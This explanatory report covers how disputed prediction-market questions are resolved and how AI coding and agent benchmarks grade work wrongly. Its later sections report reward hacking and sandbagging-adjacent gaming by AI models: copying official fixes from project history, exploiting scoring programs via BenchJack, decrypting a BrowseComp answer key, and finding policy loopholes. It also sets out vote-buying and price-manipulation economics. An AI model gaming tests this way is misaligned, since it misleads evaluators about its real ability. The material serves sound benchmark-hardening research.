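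NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports that 565 people took part in the vote, and that at least three wallets had bet on yes and voted yes. By one losing trader's count, seven voters held 50.3% of the voting power. All seven voted yes, but so did nearly everyone else, so the result would have been the same without them. The result doesn't show whether the other voters found the case for yes convincing or voted yes because they expected the large holders to.

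One more sentence in the rule could have prevented the dispute. An author who wanted to count such a deal could have written:

"An agreement counts if it ends hostilities with no expiry date, even if it leaves other issues to later talks."

An author who wanted a final settlement could have written:

"An agreement does not count if it commits the two governments to negotiate a further agreement on ending the conflict."

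Trading continued throughout the dispute. The Next Web put trading in the 15 June market at $66 million on the day of the deadline, and CTech put it at $177 million in July. Much of the later money was therefore bet on how the token holders would decide the dispute.

### What it would cost to buy the result

UMA considers its system secure if buying 51% of its tokens would cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting a vote. Shepstone gives figures from early 2026 that suggest UMA no longer passes this test for Polymarket. All the UMA tokens in circulation were worth about $44 million, so 51% would cost about $22 million, while traders had about $330 million on Polymarket.

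The ratio of 15 to 1 exaggerates the danger in some ways. Buying that many tokens would raise their price, and a corrupt vote would probably destroy much of their value. The buyer could win only what other traders had bet in the disputed markets, and would first need to take large positions in them. But many holders don't stake their tokens, so a buyer could control the vote with fewer than half of all tokens. Someone with just over 35% of the staked tokens could also block any result, because the winning answer needs 65%.

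Trading volume overstates how much someone could win because it includes resales. *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a volume of nearly $354 million for all the Iran deadlines, including those that had already passed. That is more than traders had on the whole platform in January, so the amount still at stake in the Iran markets was probably far smaller.

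Someone who already holds many tokens may be able to sway a vote without buying more. In March 2025, one holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, an estimated quarter of the vote, on how to resolve a Polymarket market about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump. The market resolved yes although nobody had confirmed a deal. Polymarket called the case unprecedented but gave no refunds. In July 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the resolution process is open to manipulation.

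### When the platform rules on its own contracts

Kalshi's staff decide how its markets resolve, usually within hours. Traders can ask for a settlement but can't force one. In unclear cases, the board's Outcome Review Committee can make a binding decision, or the company can settle at the last traded price, as it did with the Cardi B market.

This protects traders from vote buying and gives them a company that a regulator can question, but it protects them less from the company itself. Shepstone found no formal arbitration or independent appeal. In January 2026, Kalshi wrongly graded a market on whether the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games, although the team had won 12. It first refunded only the winners' stakes, and paid in full only after a journalist's report drew more than a million views. An outside reviewer with the power to reverse the decision would have helped the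 winners, whereas better drafting would not have, because the wording was already clear.

Settling at the last price gives traders a reason to manipulate it. A trader who holds 10,000 Yes contracts, expects this kind of settlement and can push the price from $0.26 to $0.40 gains $1,400, before the cost of moving the price. Kalshi's committee can set another price, but then traders depend on its discretion. An average price over the day before the dispute began would be harder to manipulate and would leave the committee less to decide.

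Polymarket's voting system also gives the platform some influence. UMA voters have never overturned Polymarket's published clarifications of a market's rules, according to an analysis that Shepstone cites. This is unsurprising, since the platform's view is an obvious guide to how others will vote. On Polymarket's American exchange, the company's own markets team decides disputed cases.

### A named panel

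In 2019, Parallel Forecast, which produced the question-writing guide, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Its members were volunteers with technical knowledge who agreed to judge AI questions that an ordinary resolver might struggle with, such as whether a new system matched an earlier one's abilities.

A panel suits an author who wants the question resolved as intended, because its members can read a technical paper and recognise a result that meets the wording by a trick. Unlike UMA voters, they lose nothing by disagreeing with one another. Forecasters also know whose judgement they are predicting. But a panellist may have a bet on the question, or work for the company whose system is under review. A panel may also disband before its questions resolve, which is a serious problem for a forecast about 2040.

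The author can manage most of this by naming the members and their replacements in advance, barring them from betting, making them step aside when their employer is involved, and requiring written reasons so that forecasters can predict the next ruling.

### Cancelling the question

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without a yes or a no. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the question was faulty, for instance because one of its assumptions failed or reasonable people disagree about its meaning. In both cases, forecasters neither gain nor lose points, which protects people who read a bad question sensibly but leaves their work on it unrewarded.

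A resolver who annuls questions selectively can distort forecasters' track records. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 10% chance, and ten happen. If the resolver annuls five of those ten because the results seem odd, only 5 of the remaining 95 questions resolve yes, or about 5%, and the forecasts look almost twice as high as they should have been.

When money is involved, cancelling also means deciding who gets what. The table shows the gain or loss for two traders who took opposite sides of a contract when Yes cost 10 cents, assuming a last price of 26 cents.

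| Payout | Bought Yes at $0.10 | Bought No at $0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0 | 0 |
| Last price | +$0.16 | −$0.16 |
| Half each | +$0.40 | −$0.40 |

Refunds look fairest but are hard to carry out once people have resold their contracts. If the first buyer sold at 60 cents and left with the profit, someone has to fund the second buyer's refund.

Paying half to each side when a question is invalid gives people a reason to write bad questions. Augur, a prediction market that opened in 2018, let anyone create a market, and its first version divided the money equally among the outcomes if a question was invalid. Someone dishonest could write a question with a hidden flaw, such as a closing date that fell before the result would be known, then buy shares in the unlikely outcome at 10 cents and collect 50 cents for each when the question was ruled invalid. Augur's second version made "invalid"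 an outcome that people could buy, so traders could use its price to spot doubtful questions.

### The letter and the intention

Disputes are harder to settle when the wording is clear but gives an answer its author evidently didn't want. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and traders who had bet on an invasion expected to be paid. Polymarket resolved the market to "No" because its rule required operations "intended to establish control" over territory.

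The argument for following the wording is that traders rely on it. Someone may have bought No because they had read that clause and expected a raid. Paying Yes would make them lose money for reading the rule correctly. It is also easy to claim afterwards that the rule's writer intended something else, and a resolver who can appeal to intention has more room to favour a friend or a large customer.

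Those who put intention first argue that a market's price should inform people about the event itself. Most people who look at a market on an invasion, and many who trade in it, want to know about the invasion. If the wording always decides disputes, careful readers profit at the expense of people who understand the subject, and the price increasingly reflects how the question was drafted. The North Korean missile market supports this view, since traders who had understood the question lost money on a formality.

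The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone could reasonably have relied on the literal reading. In August 2025, Kalshi's website named the San Francisco Unified School District as the source for a market on the 49ers' points. Kalshi called this a display error, and the contract it had filed was correct. Nobody could honestly have expected a school district to settle a football market, so correcting the error cheated no one. Courts likewise correct clerical errors in contracts when both parties plainly meant the same thing. The Venezuelan clause was different because a trader could sensibly have taken it into account when pricing the contract.

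When people have staked money, then, clear wording should be binding except for slips of that kind, and intention should decide only what the wording leaves open. Intention should count for more in an unpaid forecast or a benchmark, where following a mistaken rule misleads everyone who uses the result and correcting it costs nobody money. Following either policy consistently is better than switching between them. Shepstone quotes a trader who complains that Polymarket sometimes follows "the spirit of the market" and sometimes the strict rules, and that nobody can predict which.

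### Changing a criterion in use

**Clarification** is appropriate when the wording leaves a case open and the answer fits what a reasonable reader already expected. It is best done before the case arises, when neither side knows who will benefit. The author should leave the original text visible and date the addition. UMA's newer software does this by adding each update to a permanent history. A sharp price move after a clarification suggests that many traders had understood the question differently.

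Even changing when a contract resolves can alter the bet. Kalshi used an emergency procedure to let election contracts resolve before certification or the swearing-in, because members didn't want their money tied up for months after the result seemed clear. Early resolution is usually harmless, but in 2000 American television networks called Florida for Al Gore and withdrew the call the same night. Contracts that can resolve early need a rule for such reversals.

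**A new version** is appropriate when the old question is clear but was the wrong one to ask, or when events have made a different question more useful. The old question should run to its end under its original rule. After the June memorandum promised a "final deal", Polymarket opened a market on whether the UN Security Council would endorse it. Struct's *Will the UNSC adopt a resolution endorsing the final US-Iran deal* shows only about $3,000 of trading by 48 traders, so a better question doesn't necessarily attract traders from the old one.

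**Annul** when the wording supports neither answer, an assumption has failed, or someone has corrupted the source and no fallback exists. A surprising or unpopular result isn't a good enough reason. The grounds and the payout should be in the criterion from the start, so that the losing side can't invent them later. For a market, an author could write:

"If the wording does not settle a case, three named people decide it within seven days and publish their reasons. None of them may hold a position in this market. They follow the wording where it is clear and otherwise follow the stated purpose. If neither settles the case, they annul the question, and each contract pays its average price over the 24 hours before the event in dispute."

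## Writing tests that grade AI work correctly

Traders can dispute a resolution, but there is no appeal when a program grades AI work, so the author has to write tests that settle every case. Researchers have checked the results of coding benchmarks closely enough to estimate how often tests grade work incorrectly.

SWE-bench and its successors build each task from a change that fixed a bug or added a feature in a real software project. In SWE-bench, the AI system gets the text of the original bug report, called an issue. The system's own change, or patch, succeeds only if it passes every hidden test.

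Under this all-or-nothing rule, small faults in the tests add up. If a task has ten tests and each independently has a 3% chance of rejecting a correct patch, the task will reject about 26% of correct patches. Programmers also write these tests to confirm that their own bug fixes work, and have no reason to make them accept anyone else's.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had tried to keep such faults out of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it selected in 2024, by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the models or in the tasks.

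OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that were missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. Another 5.1% had other problems.

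These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, and faulty tests can make a task difficult. If none of the other tasks had faults, the 82 faulty tasks would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Even then, only 83.6% of the tasks would be sound, barely more than the best score.

One of the faulty tasks comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Its companion program, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored type hints, which specify what kind of data a variable holds, and asked for output like "a : String". The original programmers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. The issue doesn't mention that name. If a patch draws the diagrams correctly but doesn't define a function with that name, the test file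 stops with an error on the import line, before checking any diagrams.

The example of an unrequested feature comes from SymPy, the mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy xⁿ = a (mod p), meaning that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The original programmers fixed this along with two other reported problems. The benchmark's task describes only the missing solution, but its tests cover all three problems. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

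**Models that had seen the solutions.** A model can pass a test that requires an unstated detail if it learned that detail in training. All 12 projects in SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, for 15 turns each, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

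GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly mention. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

A faulty test therefore lowers scores unevenly. It rejects correct work from a model that has to guess the missing detail but accepts work from one that remembers it, so two models that program equally well can get different scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

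### The audit of its replacement

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks. Each task describes the problem and lists requirements and the names the new code should use, which ought to prevent faults like Pylint's. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents examined the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to both figures.

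OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the solution that the task does not specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, where the task called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

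Low-coverage tests let incorrect patches pass, while the other faults mostly cause correct patches to fail. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Weak tests are probably easier to miss because reviewers have less reason to investigate passes than a run of failures.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and, on 8 July 2026, withdrew the recommendation it had made less than five months earlier (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) introduced a corrected version with 642 tasks. Its developers had repaired 391 of the original tasks and discarded 89, about two thirds of the original total. This is far more than OpenAI's 30%, probably because the developers also strengthened tests in tasks that still worked.

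### What a score means when the tests make mistakes

If 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, even if it solved all of the 70% that are sound. Broken tasks account for at least 10.3 percentage points of its score, or about 75 tasks. That minimum is 7.7 points if 27.4% of the tasks are broken, as the agents estimated, and 14.4 points if 34.1% are, as the engineers estimated.

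Some of those passes may be deserved. A model may have written a good patch that happened to include the detail a strict test required. It may also have remembered that detail, or written half a fix that passed a weak test. All of these count equally in the score.

Someone who knows how often the tests make each kind of mistake can calculate their effect. Let p be the share of tasks that a model really solves, r the false-no rate (the share of correct solutions that the tests reject) and a the false-yes rate (the share of wrong solutions that they accept). Then

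observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

The first part counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong solutions that pass.

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve estimated how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests grade patches incorrectly. It drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve gives 25% and 8% on its website.

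With r = 24% and a = 8.5%, a model that really solves 60% of tasks scores 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.085 = 49%. One that solves 80% scores 62.5%, so a real lead of 20 points shrinks to 13.5. A model that solves fewer than about 26% of tasks scores above its true solve rate, because it gains more from wrong patches that pass than it loses from correct ones that fail.

The figures may mean something else. VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. If the tests made mistakes on 24% of correct patches and 8.5% of wrong ones, the overall error rate would lie between those two numbers and could not reach a third. The two figures add up to 32.5%, so they are probably shares of all attempts. In that case, if 60% of the patches were correct, the score would be 60 − 24 + 8.5 = 44.5%, and the rates to put in the formula would be r = 40% and a = 21%. Anyone who publishes an error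 rate should say what it is a percentage of.

Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault, since it published the audit to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It put the corresponding error rates for its own tests at 1.1% and 0.3%. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) offers some support for this difference between the benchmarks. It used a language model to score the quality of official tests, and kept 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and 110 of DeepSWE's 113. Both comparisons rely on a language model's judgement, so they could share some mistakes.

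**Working backwards from the score.** The formula can also be solved for p:

p = (observed score − a) ÷ (1 − r − a).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work graded by a language model. Estimating r and a requires a sample that people have graded correctly. In the example above, the correction converts the observed 49% to the true 60%.

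*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the grader is poor. If r and a are both 40%, the correction divides by 0.2, so a two-point error in the observed score becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. Using the same rates for several models assumes the grader makes mistakes equally often on all of them.

That assumption looks doubtful for SWE-Bench Pro. If the tests rejected 24% of correct patches from every model, a perfect model would score 76%, but the best published score is 80.3%. Datacurve's 30 tasks may have been unusually faulty. The tests also probably reject fewer correct patches from models that have memorized, or can predict, what the original programmers wrote.

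### Loosening the tests, and tightening them

A suspicious test doesn't prove that a benchmark has rejected good work, because the patches that failed it may be wrong. To check for this, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, changed the tests and graded old patches again. They first used two language models to look for tests that a reasonable correct fix could fail. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

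Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed. This time, 61% passed. Counting those patches as successes would raise the 30 submissions' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

Some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that the looser tests let through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. But the large gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless the strict tests had been rejecting a lot of correct work.

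Other researchers have tightened the tests instead. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that writes tests for code the old tests never ran, then creates plausible but wrong patches and writes more tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. Before testing those patches, the researchers had inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests were tied to the original programmers' particular solution. They had to revise or remove those tests because they made correct patches fail.

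*SWE-ABS* assumes that "a correct patch must pass" the developers' tests, although passing doesn't prove that a patch is correct. The Pylint task contradicts this assumption because its tests are too strict about a function's name. The same tests could also be too weak to detect a badly drawn diagram. Making tests stricter or more lenient overall can't fix both kinds of error, so a test author has to check them against both correct and incorrect solutions.

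A benchmark's authors can apply either kind of correction to old results by regrading saved patches, without running the models again.

### A legal upgrade: the airline case

Tests can also disagree with their instructions when the task is to follow a policy. In Sierra's τ²-bench, an AI system plays a customer service worker and a simulated customer asks for help. Under the policy in the airline section, customers can't modify basic economy bookings, the cheapest kind, except to change cabin class. Customers in higher classes can change their flights.

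Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which customers with basic economy tickets asked for different flights. The model upgraded them to a higher class, changed the flight, and in some cases moved them back down. In one example it wrote in its reasoning, "This would be within policy!" It also found that it could cancel a booking and make a new one, since the policy did not classify that as a modification. The correct response under the rubric was to refuse, so these solutions were marked wrong.

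On one reading, this is a false no, because the rubric penalised the model for following the rules it had been given. The policy allowed each step, the customer paid for the upgrade, and a human worker who suggested it would be doing the job well.

On the other reading, the rubric was right and the model had found a loophole. An airline that sells cheap tickets on condition that the flight can't change presumably doesn't want its staff to arrange a change in two steps. The later downgrade makes this reading more persuasive, because a customer who stays in the higher class has at least bought a more flexible ticket, but one who returns to basic economy ends up with a basic economy ticket on a different flight, which the policy was meant to prevent.

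Anthropic credited the model with trying to help but described a gap between the letter and the spirit of its instructions. It then tried a clearer policy, stating that the intention was to prevent modifications by any route, including indirect ones, and the behaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model could follow the restriction and that the original score partly reflected the policy's wording.

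Anthropic also made a corrected version of the airline section:

| Model | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The corrections fixed several faults in the tasks and the grading, so the loophole doesn't explain the whole difference. Anthropic was also correcting a test on which its own model had been marked down, though it submitted the changes to the benchmark's authors. Still, the table shows that grading errors can affect models unevenly. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level under the original grading and ten points apart under the corrected grading. Anthropic advised against using the original section to compare models.

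### Passing the tests and being worth merging

A patch can fix a bug and still be of little use to the people who look after the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's official code. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks, and almost all of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

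METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. ("PRs" are pull requests, which programmers use to propose changes.) For the adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who weren't told which patches were which, accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%.

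The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's after the adjustment, and 35 points below without it. The adjusted figure is fairer to the models if the maintainers rejected human patches for reasons of taste. It may be too generous if projects have raised their standards since merging those patches, because a developer using AI today has to meet the current standards.

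The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Those patches are false yeses under any sensible reading of the task. Other patches worked, but the maintainers rejected them for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. These count as successes if the test is meant to measure whether a model can fix a bug, but as false yeses if it is meant to measure how much work the model will save a maintainer.

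METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR also thought that better instructions could solve many of the style problems. Like an overly strict test, the maintainers applied standards that nobody had spelled out to the model. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models.

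METR found much less evidence that the tests reject good patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, because the two measured different things. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests would reject working solutions. METR asked maintainers whether they would merge each patch, so a patch that worked but was untidy did not count as wrongly rejected. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even if it had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

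### Drafting rules for graders

**Tests should check behaviour rather than names.** A test for the Pylint task could run pyreverse on the example in the issue and check that the diagram gives the type of `a`. It should accept both "str" and "String", since the user asked only for "something like" the latter. In another Django task, the issue is that a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year, but the hidden test goes further and requires the exact return value "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu point out that a fix could instead return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. A better test would check that nothing crashes and that the form rejects the date.

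Some names do matter, for instance when other programs will call the new function. The task should then give the name:

"Add a function called `get_annotation` to `pylint.pyreverse.utils`. Other modules will import it."

**The task should state every tested requirement.** The author can go through the tests line by line and find the sentence in the task that justifies each check. A firm convention in the existing code is also enough if a competent programmer would notice it. If a check has neither, the author has to add a sentence to the task or delete the check. For the SymPy task, this means either describing all three problems or testing only the missing solution.

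Deleting is often better than adding detail, because each added detail gives away part of the solution and makes the task longer. SWE-Bench Pro's written requirements did not prevent its faults. DeepSWE's instructions are less than half as long on average and its solutions need more than five times as much code, yet its tests seem to make far fewer mistakes.

The same rule applies to rubrics and human reviewers. If a grader will mark down a patch for ignoring the project's style, the instructions should tell the model to follow that style.

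**Tests should accept any valid approach.** Aggarwal and Hu asked their judging models to consider several competent developers who know the project and each write a correct solution after reading the task, but without seeing the tests or the original fix. The models had to judge whether all of these solutions would pass. Test authors can ask the same question, and if the answer is no, they should change the tests or the task. They also have to say which approaches are not valid, such as copying the answer from the project's history.

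For the airline, that means deciding what the restriction is for. If the airline never wants these customers to change flights, the policy could read:

"A customer who bought a basic economy ticket may not move to a different flight by any means, including upgrading first or cancelling and rebooking."

If it only wants customers to pay for flexibility, it could read:

"A customer who bought a basic economy ticket may change flights after paying for an upgrade, but may not return to basic economy afterwards."

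The rubric for the first policy should require a refusal. The rubric for the second should check the final booking and the amount paid, and should also accept a refusal if the customer declines to pay for the upgrade.

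## Stopping models from passing a test without doing the task

Better tests grade honest work more accurately, but a model can still pass without doing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) defines an unearned pass as any pass that doesn't reflect a real solution. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record of the run shows that the model knowingly bypassed the grading or misrepresented its work, and that doing so affected its grade or was meant to.

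Two of their examples come from a benchmark in which models write tests for existing software. In one, the model downloaded the project's own version of the test file and copied it, which is a violation. In the other, the model wrote all seven tests the task asked for but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The grader missed this, but nothing suggests that the model was trying to exploit the grader. Blocking access to the project's test file would prevent the copying. Fixing the second problem requires either a better check or dropping the existing-file requirement, which may not matter.

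A pass can also be misleading when the model broke no rule. Shao and colleagues describe a task that asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design, with 60 comparisons, is public. The model wrote it out, showed no sign of having searched for a design itself, and got full marks. The answer would be useful to an engineer who needed a sorting network, but the score is not evidence that the model could discover one.

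### Three routes around a task

A model can pass a test without doing the task by finding the answer, influencing the scoring program, or satisfying a check too weak to distinguish good work from bad. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind past incidents into eight classes, which the table groups by these three routes.

| Route | Classes of flaw |
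|---|---|
| Finding the answer | The model can reach the reference solution during the test |
| Influencing the scoring program | The model and the scoring program share an environment; the scoring program runs code or data from the model; it trusts results that the model could have altered; text in the submitted work can give instructions to a judging model |
| Satisfying a weak check | The check looks for matching words; the scoring logic has gaps |
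| Any of these | The model has permissions that the task doesn't need |

A task can have several flaws at once. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a virtual display with three screen sizes. Models passed it in three ways, by faking the software packages, the running program or the tool that reports the sizes. Preventing one of these would still have let models pass using the other two.

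### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and construct an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. In May 2026 they reported that BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it exploited fewer than 90% of the tasks.

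Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. In SWE-bench Verified, a single flaw affected the whole benchmark because the scoring program relied on test results that a submitted patch could change.

These scores show how far the benchmarks can be exploited, not how often models exploit them in ordinary use. BenchJack could read the scoring code, but Zhong and colleagues gave three models only the task descriptions and told them to look for shortcuts. The models could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they exploited 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack exploited nearly all of the Terminal-Bench tasks it audited.

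A coding agent then tried to repair the benchmarks. Its patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. The first patch cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang and colleagues continued with those four. Within three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

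They describe these four as benchmarks "without fatal design flaws" and chose them because the first patch had worked, so the result doesn't show that the method would repair the other six, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Fixing a benchmark that runs the model's code and the scoring program in the same process, for example, requires a redesign to separate them. Even a result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit.

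### How often models do this unprompted

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that the rates may differ because the model could see the scoring function in RE-Bench. That seems plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways.

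Luo and colleagues published newer figures in 2026. They used judging models to review 3,810 passing runs, and compared each developer's models on tasks that the models in the comparison had all passed. These are the results for SWE-Bench Pro:

| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
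| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts here if any passing attempt at it involved a violation, while METR's figures are shares of runs, so the two aren't directly comparable. The most common violation was copying the official fix from the project's version history. Rates were much lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the highest was GPT-5.6 Sol's 13%.

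The newest models may have had fewer opportunities to commit violations. Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to version histories or the internet, and they don't attribute the drop to better alignment. A model that stops exploiting a task may also start failing it, which removes the task from the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those. This accounts for only a small part of the drop, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

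**The BrowseComp answer key.** BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answer key on two of the 1,266 tasks. After hundreds of failed searches, it identified the question as possibly coming from a benchmark, worked out which one, and found the encrypted key. The password was in public code. The model tried the same thing on 16 other tasks, but technical obstacles stopped it.

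The effect on the score was small. In the multi-agent run, Anthropic found unintended solutions to 11 tasks, or 0.87% of the total. When it removed the leaks and ran those tasks again, the model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Anthropic did not consider this an alignment failure, because it had put no limits on the model's search. That seems reasonable, but the task could have set a limit:

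"You may search the open web, but do not look for this benchmark, its questions or its answer key. An answer obtained from them scores zero."

Someone would have to check the search records to enforce this.

### Judging the result or the method

Grading only the result takes less work and leaves a model free to choose its method, but it gives full credit to a copied answer. The alternative is to also grade how the model reached the result.

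In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried this on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer service benchmark with the airline policy. τ-bench mainly checks whether the booking or order database ends up in the right state. They counted a success only if the agent also followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and the type of task. In the retail section, Mistral Large 3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which reversed their ranking.

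Cao and colleagues call these cases "corrupt successes", but the figures don't measure how often agents cheat. An agent that misquotes a refund rule serves the customer badly, though the mistake may not help it pass. The all-or-nothing rule also treats a minor slip as severely as a forbidden refund, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Process rules could penalise ingenuity. In the airline case, the rubric rejected an upgrade even though the policy permitted each step. Cao and colleagues' data allow a partial test of whether they do. They checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline section by hand and found that 4.8% to 6.2% of the accusations were wrong, depending on the model. Some errors came from wording, as when an agent used "forfeited" for "non-refundable", and others from faults in the simulated customer.

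So a judging model seems to make few false accusations when the policy is explicit. But the manual check relied on the same policy, so it couldn't show whether that policy was too narrow. The manual check also found tasks that didn't account for legitimate alternative solutions. In some of these, the check on the final database penalised a solution that another check accepted, so grading only the result can also penalise ingenious solutions.

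The objection is stronger against rules that prescribe steps. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that exhaustive fixed rules could unfairly penalise "valid exploration", and describes using a model with a rubric to judge behaviour that depends on context. *AgentLens* (2026) compares each run with several successful solutions. This allows for more than one approach, but a new approach might resemble none of those solutions.

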